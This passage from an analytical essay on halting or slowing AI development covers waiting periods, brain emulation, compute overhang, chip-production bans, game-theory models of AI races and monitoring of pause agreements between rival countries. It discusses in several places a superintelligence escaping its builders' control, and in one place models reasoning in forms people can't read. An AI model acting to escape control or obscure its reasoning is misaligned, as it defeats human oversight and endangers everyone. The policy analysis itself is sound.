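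Perplexity doesn't reflect most gains from post-training, so a limit on it might push companies toward more post-training. Capability could then keep rising while every company stayed within the limit. The other evaluations that OpenAI wants to use alongside perplexity might partly solve this problem.

#### Amodei's waiting period

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a stop or a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build AI first, expects great benefits from it and thinks people can build it safely. But he wants legislation to slow AI development. Companies would have to assess risks, give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and meet safety thresholds before advancing. The government could block unsafe models. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls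 for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports his most specific limit, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a frontier model to train the next generation.

The effect of this wait depends on how strong the feedback loop is. In the earlier example of a strong loop, with *r* = 2, the first ten doublings of capability take about 40 months, and all later ones happen within the next six weeks. Suppose every doubling requires a new model and all research stops during each wait. With a 90-day wait between doublings, the first ten take about 67 months. Each later doubling takes at least about three months, so capability can grow at most about 16-fold a year. With a 60-day wait, the maximum is about 64-fold.

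The wait would therefore turn runaway growth into very fast exponential growth. In practice it would slow growth less, because people and older models could keep working, and a new model might be much more than twice as capable as the last. The wait might still give safety researchers time to notice that something was wrong, but in this example it would postpone a Singularity by a few years at most, and perhaps only a few months.

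Amodei has also delayed the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks and says he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety or security by January. Critics want much more. Common Dreams reports that AI safety experts think his proposals would not stop the most dangerous advances. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects to Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front to set an example on safety, arguing that it encourages other companies to race toward superintelligence too and that the example itself is "woefully inadequate".

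#### The employees' letter

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. The tools would be used to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and Pachocki.

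Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* points out that the signatories were asking for preparations, not for anyone to change pace yet. All research could continue, so carrying out their request would not even postpone a Singularity. But governments would need those preparations to enforce almost any stronger proposal.

### Stopping AI but not brain research

Altman's remark about people becoming more capable suggests a different partial halt, in which AI research stops and brain research continues. This option is attractive because human enhancement or brain emulation begins with human minds, so it might be a safer path to greater intelligence.

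Drugs, genetic changes or implants might enhance people's ability to solve hard problems, including how to make AI safe. But enhanced people would also be better at inventing dangerous technologies, so some writers in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey want to improve people's motives as well as their intelligence. Connecting brains to computers may not keep people in charge for long. De Garis argued that the electronic part of such a mind would dwarf the biological part, leaving something that hardly differed from an AI.

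Emulation avoids some of these problems, since a copied brain would be easier to study and speed up than a living one. The neuroscientist Randal Koene considers emulation more feasible and more reliable than designing a safe AGI. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest that a trusted group of researchers might be among the first people emulated. At 100 times normal speed, the group could do ten years of work in about five weeks, perhaps enough to solve the problems of AI safety before anyone else caught up. The group would also have tremendous power over everyone else, so its members would have to be extremely trustworthy.

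Even if the first emulated minds had human values, later ones might not. The economist Robin Hanson expects employers to copy the emulated workers who are most productive and most willing to be copied. After many rounds of this selection, most emulated minds might not care about being deleted as long as another copy survived.

A more immediate objection is that emulation research might produce brain-like AI first, because an emulation has to reproduce every detail that matters, while an AI designer needs only the principles. Yudkowsky compares this to flight, where learning aerodynamics and building a Boeing 747 was much easier than enlarging a living bird until it could carry passengers would be. Sotala and Yampolskiy, by contrast, suggest that someone who knows nothing about architecture may find it easier to copy a sturdy house than to design one.

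Which analogy fits better depends on how simple the principles of the cortex are. If Byrnes is right that they are fairly simple, researchers will probably find them long before anyone can copy a whole brain, and people who broke the halt on AI could then use them. Governments could try to allow brain mapping while restricting research on how the cortex learns, but this would be difficult because theorists can use the maps to test their ideas. Sotala and Yampolskiy think emulation research need not speed up AGI research very much, and neuroscience's small contribution to recent AI gives that view some support.

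Even if emulation came first, this partial halt might not prevent a Singularity, because a large population of fast emulated minds could cause one. Supporters might prefer that outcome because the minds in charge would once have been human, but then they would be seeking a safer Singularity rather than trying to prevent one. Modest enhancement might not lead to a Singularity, because children with genetic improvements would take about two decades to grow up, and people only somewhat more intelligent than today's best scientists might not leave everyone else behind.

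### Which partial halts would prevent a Singularity

| Partial halt | Likely effect on a Singularity | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban on making general-purpose AI more capable | Prevents it for as long as brain emulation remains infeasible | Regulators can recognize the relevant research, and existing models are not already enough |
| Ban on superintelligence until it is safe and has public support | Postpones it, or prevents it if nobody meets the conditions | Regulators can stop development short of the line |
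| Fixed cap on training compute | Postpones it | Methods keep improving, so that superintelligence eventually fits under the cap |
| Plan A | Postpones it to about 2040 | The United States and China keep their agreement, and secret projects remain slow |
| Limits relative to human ability | Prevents it while the limits stay near the human level | Every developer takes part, and the tests are hard to game |
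| Wait of 60 to 90 days between models | Postpones it by months or a few years | Companies rely on their newest models to build the next ones |

Taken literally, premise 3 is false. A halt that exempted only research on spam filters would be partial, and it would work about as well as a total one. The same is true of many larger exemptions, including most AI research on medical images or protein shapes, as long as inspectors watched for methods with wider uses.

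The premise is much more plausible for halts that let people keep making general-purpose AI more capable. A cap on compute weakens as methods improve, a waiting period ends, and companies can find abilities that a test does not measure. Such a halt could prevent a Singularity only if progress ran into some other limit, for instance if superintelligence needed more compute than a cap allowed even with the best possible methods. A mild halt could also postpone a Singularity for a long time if the feedback loop were weak.

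A total halt would prevent the steady progress through legal research that undermines these milder measures. But it could still collapse, and people could still hide chips. Stopping the harmless parts of AI research would do little about either problem, and could make both worse by giving more people a reason to oppose or break the halt. A permanent, well-enforced ban on general-purpose AI research would therefore achieve nearly everything a total halt could, at least until brain emulation became practical.

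A temporary halt would be enough for someone who only wants superintelligence to be safe, as long as it lasted until the safety research was done. Nobody knows how long that research would take.

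## When a halt would have to begin and how long it could last

Even a halt that lasts only until researchers finish the safety work needs a starting date. According to Premise 4, it must start at once because delay makes a halt harder. Advocates of an immediate halt usually argue that people can't unlearn what they know, that the stock of hardware keeps growing, and that nobody knows where the point of no return is.

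### Whether people can forget how to build something

Sociologists have studied this question for nuclear weapons. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that weapons designers rely on tacit knowledge, the skill and judgment that people never fully write down. If design work stopped and the last designers trained no successors, nuclear weapons could be uninvented in the limited sense that a country that wanted the bomb again would have to reinvent much of it instead of copying it.

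Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a 1960s experiment in which the Livermore laboratory in California asked three young physicists to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. The laboratory picked them because they knew nothing about such weapons. They produced a credible design, which weakens the idea of uninvention but does not refute it, because a design is not yet a working weapon.

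How to build AI would probably be harder to forget than how to build nuclear weapons. Computers can follow training code exactly, and anyone who has a released model's weights can run the model. Some skills are tacit, such as keeping a training run stable across thousands of chips, and they might fade if nobody practiced them for a generation. But newcomers could learn much of this from today's models. Each further year of research therefore adds knowledge that a later halt could not remove. This knowledge mostly accumulates gradually, which is a reason to start a halt soon but doesn't mean next month would be too late.

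### More chips every year

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses. Epoch AI estimates that this computing power tripled in 2025. Quarterly additions were growing about sixfold a year in 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that their growth has slowed to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

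Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on how many chips escape monitoring, not on their share of the total. If inspectors missed 1.5% of the stock, as projected in Plan A, they would miss the equivalent of 225,000 H100s out of 15 million. If the stock tripled again, they would miss 675,000 at the same rate. Scher and colleagues also think governments probably don't have large secret data centers yet, but may build some once they see how much superintelligence would matter to their power. Unlike knowledge, though, chips wear out, and governments can confiscate or destroy them.

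### An unmarked point of no return

A halt could suddenly become much harder if someone trained a model that could do AI research without people or cause a catastrophe just by running. Governments would then also have to control the use of existing models. This would probably require more invasive measures, according to Scher and colleagues, who want the halt to begin before that point. But nobody can reliably predict when a model will reach it.

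Past progress gives some reassurance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, observes that general capabilities tend not to make large, sudden jumps. It finds most arguments for future jumps weak but gives more weight to threshold effects. For example, asking a model to reason step by step improved its answers only once models had passed a certain size. Similarly, a model might gain several abilities at once when its reasoning becomes coherent enough.

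Even steady progress might leave little time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains that companies can put a better model to work on AI research almost immediately, but usually need years to build the factories and data centers for better hardware. If software feedback is strong, the time left after a clear warning could be too short for governments to negotiate a halt. Of the three claims, only this one could justify starting at once, and only for people who think the threshold may be close. That fear is reasonable, because AI is already speeding up the work of at least one leading laboratory.

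### Overhang

A common objection to halting early is that a halt might store up a sudden jump. This is the problem of overhang, and it arises in four steps:

1. Governments stop the training of more capable models, but factories keep making chips, which companies use to run existing models.
2. If the stock triples every year, there are 27 times as many chips after three years.
3. The halt ends or someone breaks it, and developers can immediately attempt training runs that they would otherwise have reached over several years.
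4. New abilities arrive in quick succession, leaving people little time to notice problems with one model before the next appears.

Overhang is dangerous because AI advances quickly once a halt ends, even though it is no more capable at that point than it would have been without the halt. Bostrom (2026) adds in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people would have missed the chance to learn to live with weaker systems first.

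Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* estimates how much extra compute could speed up an intelligence explosion under Plan A, which slows software progress from about 2030 but lets compute grow. Compute rises about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The planners estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year would therefore run 5², or 25, times as fast and take about two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the same explosion would run 5⁴, or 625, times as fast and take about 14 hours.

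Overhang also increases the number of people who could cause an intelligence explosion. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) warned that cheap, powerful hardware might let small teams build superintelligence, whereas the first large company able to afford it would be easy to see. Methods can create an overhang too. Under Plan A, even banned algorithms are public, so anyone who broke the ban could use years of forbidden improvements at once.

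How much harm a failed halt would do depends on what would happen without one. Someone who thinks an ordinary intelligence explosion is 99% likely to kill everyone would see little added harm in a failed halt that made it faster. But if, without a halt, a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion and the risk of extinction was 10%, a halt that let chips pile up could make things much worse.

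#### Stopping the chip factories

One response is to ban the production of new AI chips, which would take a separate rule because a total halt covers only research. The stock of chips would then stop growing and shrink as old ones failed. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments also dismantled the existing chips and the industry that supplies them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild enough to attempt superintelligence. Their proposed treaty doesn't require this, because they want people to keep using today's AI and hope that monitoring will be enough.

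Forethought leans toward banning new compute and chip factories while letting software improve slowly. One drawback is that stolen software is easier to hide than stolen hardware. Another is that limiting chips would push developers toward smaller, more efficient models that reason in a form people can't read, and these are probably less safe than large models that reason in readable text. But Forethought argues that governments could more easily change their minds later, because they can always allow more chips, whereas few would willingly destroy data centers their economies had come to depend on.

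*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes an AI Futures Project proposal in which the United States would put new data centers in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war, or disable them with kill switches. Forethought doubts that either government would destroy them, because destroying the data centers and the factories that could build replacements would wreck much of the economy on both sides. A few days of hesitation might be enough for the side that cheated to win.

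A ban on chip production alone would still let an overhang of methods build up. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, because researchers made so many past discoveries with few chips. To keep both overhangs from growing, a halt would have to cover both research and chip production. Overhang is therefore a good objection to a halt that lets either one continue, but a much weaker objection to a halt that stops both.

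### Gan's model of a pause between rivals

Growing compute could also end a halt early by making it easier to cheat. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this for two countries that agree to a 36-month pause. In the model, the pause begins at a dangerous moment, when AI can already automate the engineering side of AI research. At full speed, the leading country would need another 18 months to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

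#### The leader and the follower

The second country, the follower, is six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up ideas from the leader. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the gap each month and at first accounts for 81% of the follower's progress.

If only the leader stops, the follower does not catch up in six months. There is less left to copy as the gap closes, until the follower has only its own slower research to rely on. In a simplified version where that research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time is

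*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*

where *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and *u* is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from research when the leader stops. In Gan's full example the follower needs 12 months, which is how long the leader could safely pause alone.

When both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but their stocks of chips keep doubling every six months. A follower that starts cheating later has more chips to cheat with. If it starts cheating on the first day, it needs 12 months to overtake the paused leader. If it complies for a year first, it needs only 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. The leader has to discover the cheating and respond within that time.

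#### What monitoring has to achieve

Gan assigns the follower a value of 2.5 for a pause that both countries keep, 3.2 for getting away with cheating, and 1.0 for an open race. If the leader catches the follower cheating in time, the leader restarts its own program and the two race, so the follower gets 1.0. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of getting caught reaches about 32%, because its expected value is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as keeping the pause.

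A 32% chance of catching a cheat is therefore enough, but inspectors must achieve it in less and less time, which takes more intensive and expensive monitoring. Each country will pay at most 1.5 for this monitoring, because the pause is worth only 1.5 more to it than the race. At Gan's assumed price, that buys enough monitoring only while the follower would need at least 6.89 months to catch up. In the example, the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months in month 18.9, and from then on both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

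| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Never holds |

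Matched safety research makes the pause safer, which Gan models by lowering the chance of catastrophe during cooperation from 10% to 6.8%. This makes the pause worth more and cheating less tempting. The model stops applying at the limit of 31.8 months, because the scheduled restart then comes before a cheating follower could catch up.

#### Which assumptions matter

Gan says that no evidence guides the choice of how much the countries value survival and control. The dates also depend heavily on the price of monitoring, which is another assumption, and on the growth of compute. By contrast, doubling the 18 months to 36 moves the first result only from 18.9 to 19.1. The dates therefore don't predict how long a real treaty would last, but the time to respond shrinks whatever values are chosen.

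Gan may overstate the usefulness of cheating by treating being overtaken as a strategic defeat, since in the main example the leader would still reach the final stage first, in month 39.6, after restarting on schedule. The main example also assumes much lower risks than the scenario behind the model, where a race brings an 80% chance of catastrophe. When Gan uses those higher risks, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart is not believable. A race becomes survivable enough for the threat to work only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation then holds only until month 10.4.

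The model also assumes that chips keep accumulating. If chip production stopped, the follower's catch-up time would stop shrinking, so it would not cause the agreement to run out. Plan A's five-year pause is much longer than any limit in the table, so its supporters would need cheaper monitoring, slower growth in compute or some other safeguard.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion paper, finds that having more compute after a pause can reduce risk, because a developer that restarts with more chips spends less time at each later, dangerous stage. In the paper's example, this benefit outweighs the risk of keeping the current model in use during the pause, provided the pause starts before month 12.8. The result assumes that danger rises only in proportion to speed. If very fast progress is disproportionately dangerous, as people who worry about overhang believe, a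 faster restart could increase the risk.

### Too early or too late

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wanted countries to act "right now" and cited polls in which 64–69% of Americans supported a pause. But Scher and colleagues (2025) thought neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

Bostrom warns that if a halt starts before most people see the danger, they may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would do some good. Another reason to wait is that he expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the actual system they are worried about, with very rapid progress for weeks or months and fairly fast progress for about another year. In many of his examples, the best course is to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before using it widely.

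His plan works only if developers recognize the right moment, can keep the system contained, and are willing to stop when they have the most to lose by stopping. Scher and colleagues think letting anyone build such a system is too risky. The two sides disagree mainly about whether people could control the system while studying it.

Some people expect governments to act after a visible accident, which would give them public support and a clear target. An accident with a fairly weak model could come early enough to be a useful warning. But if the model could already run AI research by itself, its weights would already exist, perhaps in several copies, and a ban on training would no longer be enough.

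Scher and colleagues propose to build up to their treaty in stages, beginning with transparency and measures that build confidence between countries. Governments could take these first steps now, without agreeing on how close the danger is, and could then start a halt much faster later. This partly answers premise 4. Delay does make a halt harder, but much of the difficulty comes from being unprepared, and governments can prepare before a halt begins.

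### What would end a halt

The simplest way to end a halt is to set a date in advance. Everyone knows what they have agreed to, and cheating becomes less useful near the end. In Gan's main example, a follower that began cheating in the last four months could not overtake the leader before research resumed. But the date may arrive before the safety work is done. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the risk substantially and still not be enough. The philosopher Toby Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*.

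Ending a halt when a system passes a safety test would make its length depend on what researchers have learned. Bostrom compares repeated testing with waiting for a fixed time and finds that testing does better because safe systems can go ahead quickly while dangerous ones wait. His tests are deliberately crude. A system with a 10% chance of causing catastrophe passes nine times out of ten, and one with a 20% chance passes eight times out of ten, so a single pass barely distinguishes them. A total halt would also prevent testing, because no one would be allowed to build a system to test.

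The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence requires strong public support as well as scientific agreement about safety. Public consent is more useful as an extra condition than as a substitute for a safety test. Voters can decide whether to accept the risk that remains, but they can't judge by themselves whether a system is safe. They also have different interests. Bostrom points out that old and sick people have more reason to want superintelligence soon, since they may not live to benefit from it later. Nobody has said how a worldwide public would give its consent, or what would happen if one large country agreed and another refused.

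The last option is a permanent halt, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan S. Bostrom fears that a pause could become permanent by accident if officials keep extending it. *Executive summary*, an online summary of Plan A, gives one of the main objections to a deliberately permanent halt, which is that the risk of someone secretly defecting grows the longer a pause lasts.

### Preventing a Singularity and delaying one

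A halt meant to delay a Singularity succeeds if it lasts until people are ready. If a planned ten-year halt collapses after eight, people have still gained eight years, though any harm from the overhang counts against that gain. Preventing a Singularity requires a halt that lasts indefinitely, and a single failure can undo it.

Even a small yearly risk of collapse adds up over decades. If a halt has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it has an 82% chance of lasting ten years, a 36% chance of lasting fifty and a 13% chance of lasting a hundred. A 90% chance of lasting a century would require a yearly risk of about 0.1%. The risk probably wouldn't stay constant. It might rise as computers improved for other purposes, or as brain emulation became practical. It might fall if the skills died out and people came to regard building superintelligence as unthinkable.

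Preventing the singularity permanently would require lowering the risk over time. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) argues that countries can make disarmament harder to reverse by dismantling the whole system behind the weapons, including its materials, skills and institutions, and the meanings people attach to it. For AI, that would mean scrapping chips and chip factories, closing laboratories, letting researchers' skills lapse and removing the prestige of building more capable systems.

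People who want only to delay the singularity would need to keep researchers who understand advanced AI, computers to test it on, and institutions that can decide when to resume research. The same people and machines would make the halt easier to break. Governments would have to choose between delay and prevention fairly early, because a permanent halt would have to destroy much of what a temporary one needs to end safely.

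## Why the halt would have to be worldwide

A government can close only the laboratories in its own territory. According to premise 5, one project anywhere would be enough to bring about a Singularity, so a halt meant to delay or prevent one must cover the whole world. The premise is plausible as a claim about technology, since a superintelligence built in one country would affect all the others. Whether some country would carry on after the rest had stopped is a separate and much more disputed question.

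### Vinge's argument from competition

Vinge thought research would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it. Each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law against thinking machines "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also thought that any safety rules strict enough to control a superhuman machine would make it clearly less capable than an unrestricted one, and that competition would favor the more dangerous design.

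A country that stops alone may well lose its lead, but that doesn't make the Singularity inevitable. The new leader may reach it much later than the old one would have. In Gan's model of two rivals, a leader that stops slows the follower too, because the follower then has less to copy.

Vinge also assumed that whoever builds the machine gets the advantage. But a superintelligence that escaped its builder's control would give the builder no advantage over anyone else. Governments that expected this would have less reason to compete. Researchers can use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out how much less.

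### From a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a prisoner's dilemma to describe the usual argument for racing, which the paper goes on to reject. A country gets 4 points if it races alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. Each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, because it gets 4 points instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 2 points each, when they could have had 3 if both had held back.

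In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races.

An online essay, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, explains how the fear of losing control turns the first game into the second. Suppose that winning the race with a controllable superintelligence is worth 1 point and losing costs 1 point. If the superintelligence escapes, both countries lose 9 points, whoever built it. If nobody builds it, both get 0, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. Country A's average payoff then depends on the risk of escape:

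| Who races | A's payoff, 5% risk of escape | A's payoff, 20% risk of escape |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | 0.5 | −1 |
| Both countries | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| Only B | −1.4 | −2.6 |

At a 5% risk, A does better by racing, whatever B does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At a 20% risk, A does best by holding back if B also holds back, so it is an assurance game.

The change comes at the point where racing alone is worth no more than mutual restraint. If *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the harm from an escape, this happens at a risk of

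*p* = *W* / (*W* + *D*)

The threshold is 10% if an escape is nine times as bad as winning is good, 1% if it is 99 times as bad, and 50% if the harm and the benefit are equal.

The formula leaves out the harm from losing the race, because a country that races alone can't lose. Greater fear of a rival's victory therefore can't turn an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does mean each country must be more confident that the other will hold back before it does so itself. At the 20% risk in the table, A should hold back if it thinks B is at least 44% likely to do the same. If the harm from losing were 5 points instead of 1, that threshold would rise to 71%.

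Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find a similar threshold, despite their title. In their model for the research organization RAND, someone is certain to build AGI, and two countries choose only whether to accelerate. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(*F* − *S*) > *c*

where *F* is the payoff for coming first, *S* is the payoff for coming second, and *x* is the chance that a country that doesn't accelerate still beats one that does. Both countries pay the cost *c* if either accelerates. If coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2 and *x* is a quarter, the left side is 2, so the race becomes an assurance game once the shared cost is above 2.

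Rivals who repeatedly face the same dilemma can often sustain cooperation by threatening to retaliate later against anyone who defects. Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI arrives only once and ends the game, so retaliation has to harm the defector before then. In their repeated version of the game, cooperation is easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime.

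### Whether fear of disaster would restrain anyone

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that people who want to race should accept that the race is an assurance game. The usual reason for racing is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but a system that powerful would also be disastrous to lose control of. Rivals might attack the data centers before the project was finished, and the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own country's democracy. In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and holding back alone 0. A country with these payoffs should hold back if it is more than about 11% confident that its rival will.

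They also describe a case in which a frightened government would still race. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and believes there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers equally bad whether or not China keeps control. A government that cares only about its own survival would choose the 10% risk.

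A more pessimistic paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), describes a "fatalistic equilibrium" in which players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. In the table above, if B races at a 20% risk, the possibility of escape lowers A's average payoff by 1.8 points whether or not A races. Making the disaster a hundred times worse would lower the payoffs of both options equally, so A would still race. Fear of disaster therefore encourages a country to hold back only if it thinks its rival might do the same.

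Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, are more hopeful, because in their model a country that pauses can still beat one that races, and it then builds superintelligence safely. They assume that a racing winner has a 15% chance of losing control. For two equally capable countries in a winner-take-all race, with little doubt that superintelligence is possible, their formulas give three outcomes:

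- Both countries race if they think losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, they are in an assurance game.
- Above that, each country pauses even if the other races.

Greater doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence lowers both thresholds. A large gap between the countries can cause a different problem, because the leader may feel safe enough to pause while the country behind sees that pause as its only chance to overtake.

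This argument supports delaying superintelligence but has little bearing on preventing it. In the paper's version of a pause, both countries continue toward superintelligence with maximum safety, and one eventually wins. Under a permanent halt nobody would win, so restraint would be worth less. Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, two of the paper's authors, are also at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

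All these results depend on what leaders believe. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* mentions that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the risk of doom at 10% or more, which would be enough to make the race an assurance game if doom is at least nine times as bad as winning is good. But a commenter replied that getting superintelligence soon could let an individual leader live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. Such a leader might value winning much more highly.

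Leaders who think the risk is tiny and the benefits are large may be in another game, called deadlock, in which each side prefers a race to mutual restraint. Better inspections would not help, because neither side wants an agreement.

### What more competitors would do to the risk

A race with more than two competitors can become more dangerous even if each of them is sensible. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams that are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and that team's safety level is the probability that it avoids a disaster.

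The teams also feel some enmity, *e*. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at *e* = 0, a team doesn't care who wins. If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, the probability of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. With *μ* = 1, the results are:

| Number of teams | Risk of disaster, enmity 1 | Risk of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
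| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% |

Cutting corners speeds a team up by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the danger this creates matters to the team's decision only in the case where it wins, and it is less likely to win against more rivals. A team with more rivals therefore has less reason to be careful.

Knowing rivals' capabilities can increase the risk. For two teams at full enmity, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each knows the other's capability, because a leader with a close competitor takes more chances. Adding teams lowers the risk only when each team knows just its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. A larger field then makes it more likely that the winner is capable enough not to need risks. With *μ* = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

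No team in this model can decide to stop, so the model can't be used to predict whether a halt would hold. It does suggest that if three of five competitors dropped out, the remaining two would probably be more careful, but one of them would still build the AI. Such a partial halt would be a gain for people who mainly want superintelligence to be safe, but not for people who want to prevent a Singularity.

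Slowing down can also backfire when only one side does it. In Gan's model, the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If the follower keeps racing, limiting the risk the leader takes each month makes the leader's program safer but increases the danger to the world. The limit slows the leader most at the late, dangerous stage, so the follower catches up.

### How few governments would have to agree

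A halt must cover every country, but it doesn't need every country's consent. American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable models. Competitors such as OpenAI and Anthropic count as one actor if the US government is able and willing to stop both. Katzke and Futerman think the United States and its allies are uniquely placed to build superintelligence, and that China may be able to compete. Roussel and colleagues model only two players because computing power and talent are so concentrated, though they expect more players would make a pause harder to sustain.

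The chip supply is concentrated too. Nvidia, in the United States, designs most AI chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only seller of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States can also make advanced chips, and China makes its own AI chips with older equipment. If the United States, China and the few other countries in this supply chain agreed on a halt, they could cut off new chips to everyone else without their consent.

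Countries in the agreement would still have to deal with chips that other countries already owned. Suppose a country outside the agreement had the equivalent of 225,000 H100s, about as many as inspectors might miss under Plan A. Running together at half speed, those chips could repeat Grok 4's training in less than two months.

If only the United States halted, developers elsewhere would be close behind. Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI reports that public models trail the best private ones by only six to seven months on tests of hacking ability. Gan also assumes that the follower starts six months behind, but took that figure from the AI Futures Project's scenario, so it is not independent evidence about China.

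If research continues, the number of governments that would have to agree to a halt will grow, possibly to nearly all of them, because better methods would eventually let almost any country, and many private groups, afford to train a model like Grok 4. An early halt might need only a handful of governments to agree, as long as it also stopped research on training methods.

Smaller countries can't force the United States and China to stop. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in principle refuse to supply chips or chipmaking machines, but they would be defying the United States, which they rely on most for their defense.

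### Brain research is spread more widely

Cortical research is not similarly concentrated. The United States, China, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and the European Union have all funded large brain-research programs, and universities and hospitals in many other countries also do brain research. A few suppliers could perhaps restrict access to electron microscopes, but someone trying to work out how the cortex learns may need little more than published data and an ordinary computer.

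A small brain project can't bring about a Singularity at present. Scanning a human brain would take so many electron microscopes that other countries would probably notice. A small team might discover the cortex's learning rule, but a worldwide halt on AI would already forbid using that rule to build a mind. Without that halt, banning cortical research in a few countries would achieve very little, because researchers elsewhere would keep publishing.

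According to a theory by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, arms control agreements work best when inspectors can easily tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, and when neither the armed forces nor the civilian economy depends heavily on it. Katzke and Futerman apply this theory to AI. They think that agreements on AI in general would not meet these conditions but that one on superintelligence could, because a superintelligence project would stand out.

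That argument was more convincing in 2024 than it is now, because the companies nearest to superintelligence sell their models to ordinary businesses and use the same kinds of chips for research and for customers. Katzke and Futerman conceded that control would be harder if developers could train on scattered computers or needed much less compute. Cortical research is more clearly hard to police, since a map of brain tissue looks the same whether its makers want to treat epilepsy or emulate a mind. A total halt would therefore have to cover brain research, which is difficult to police worldwide, as well as AI, where a few governments still have most of the control.

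### Whether a ban would bind only the law-abiding

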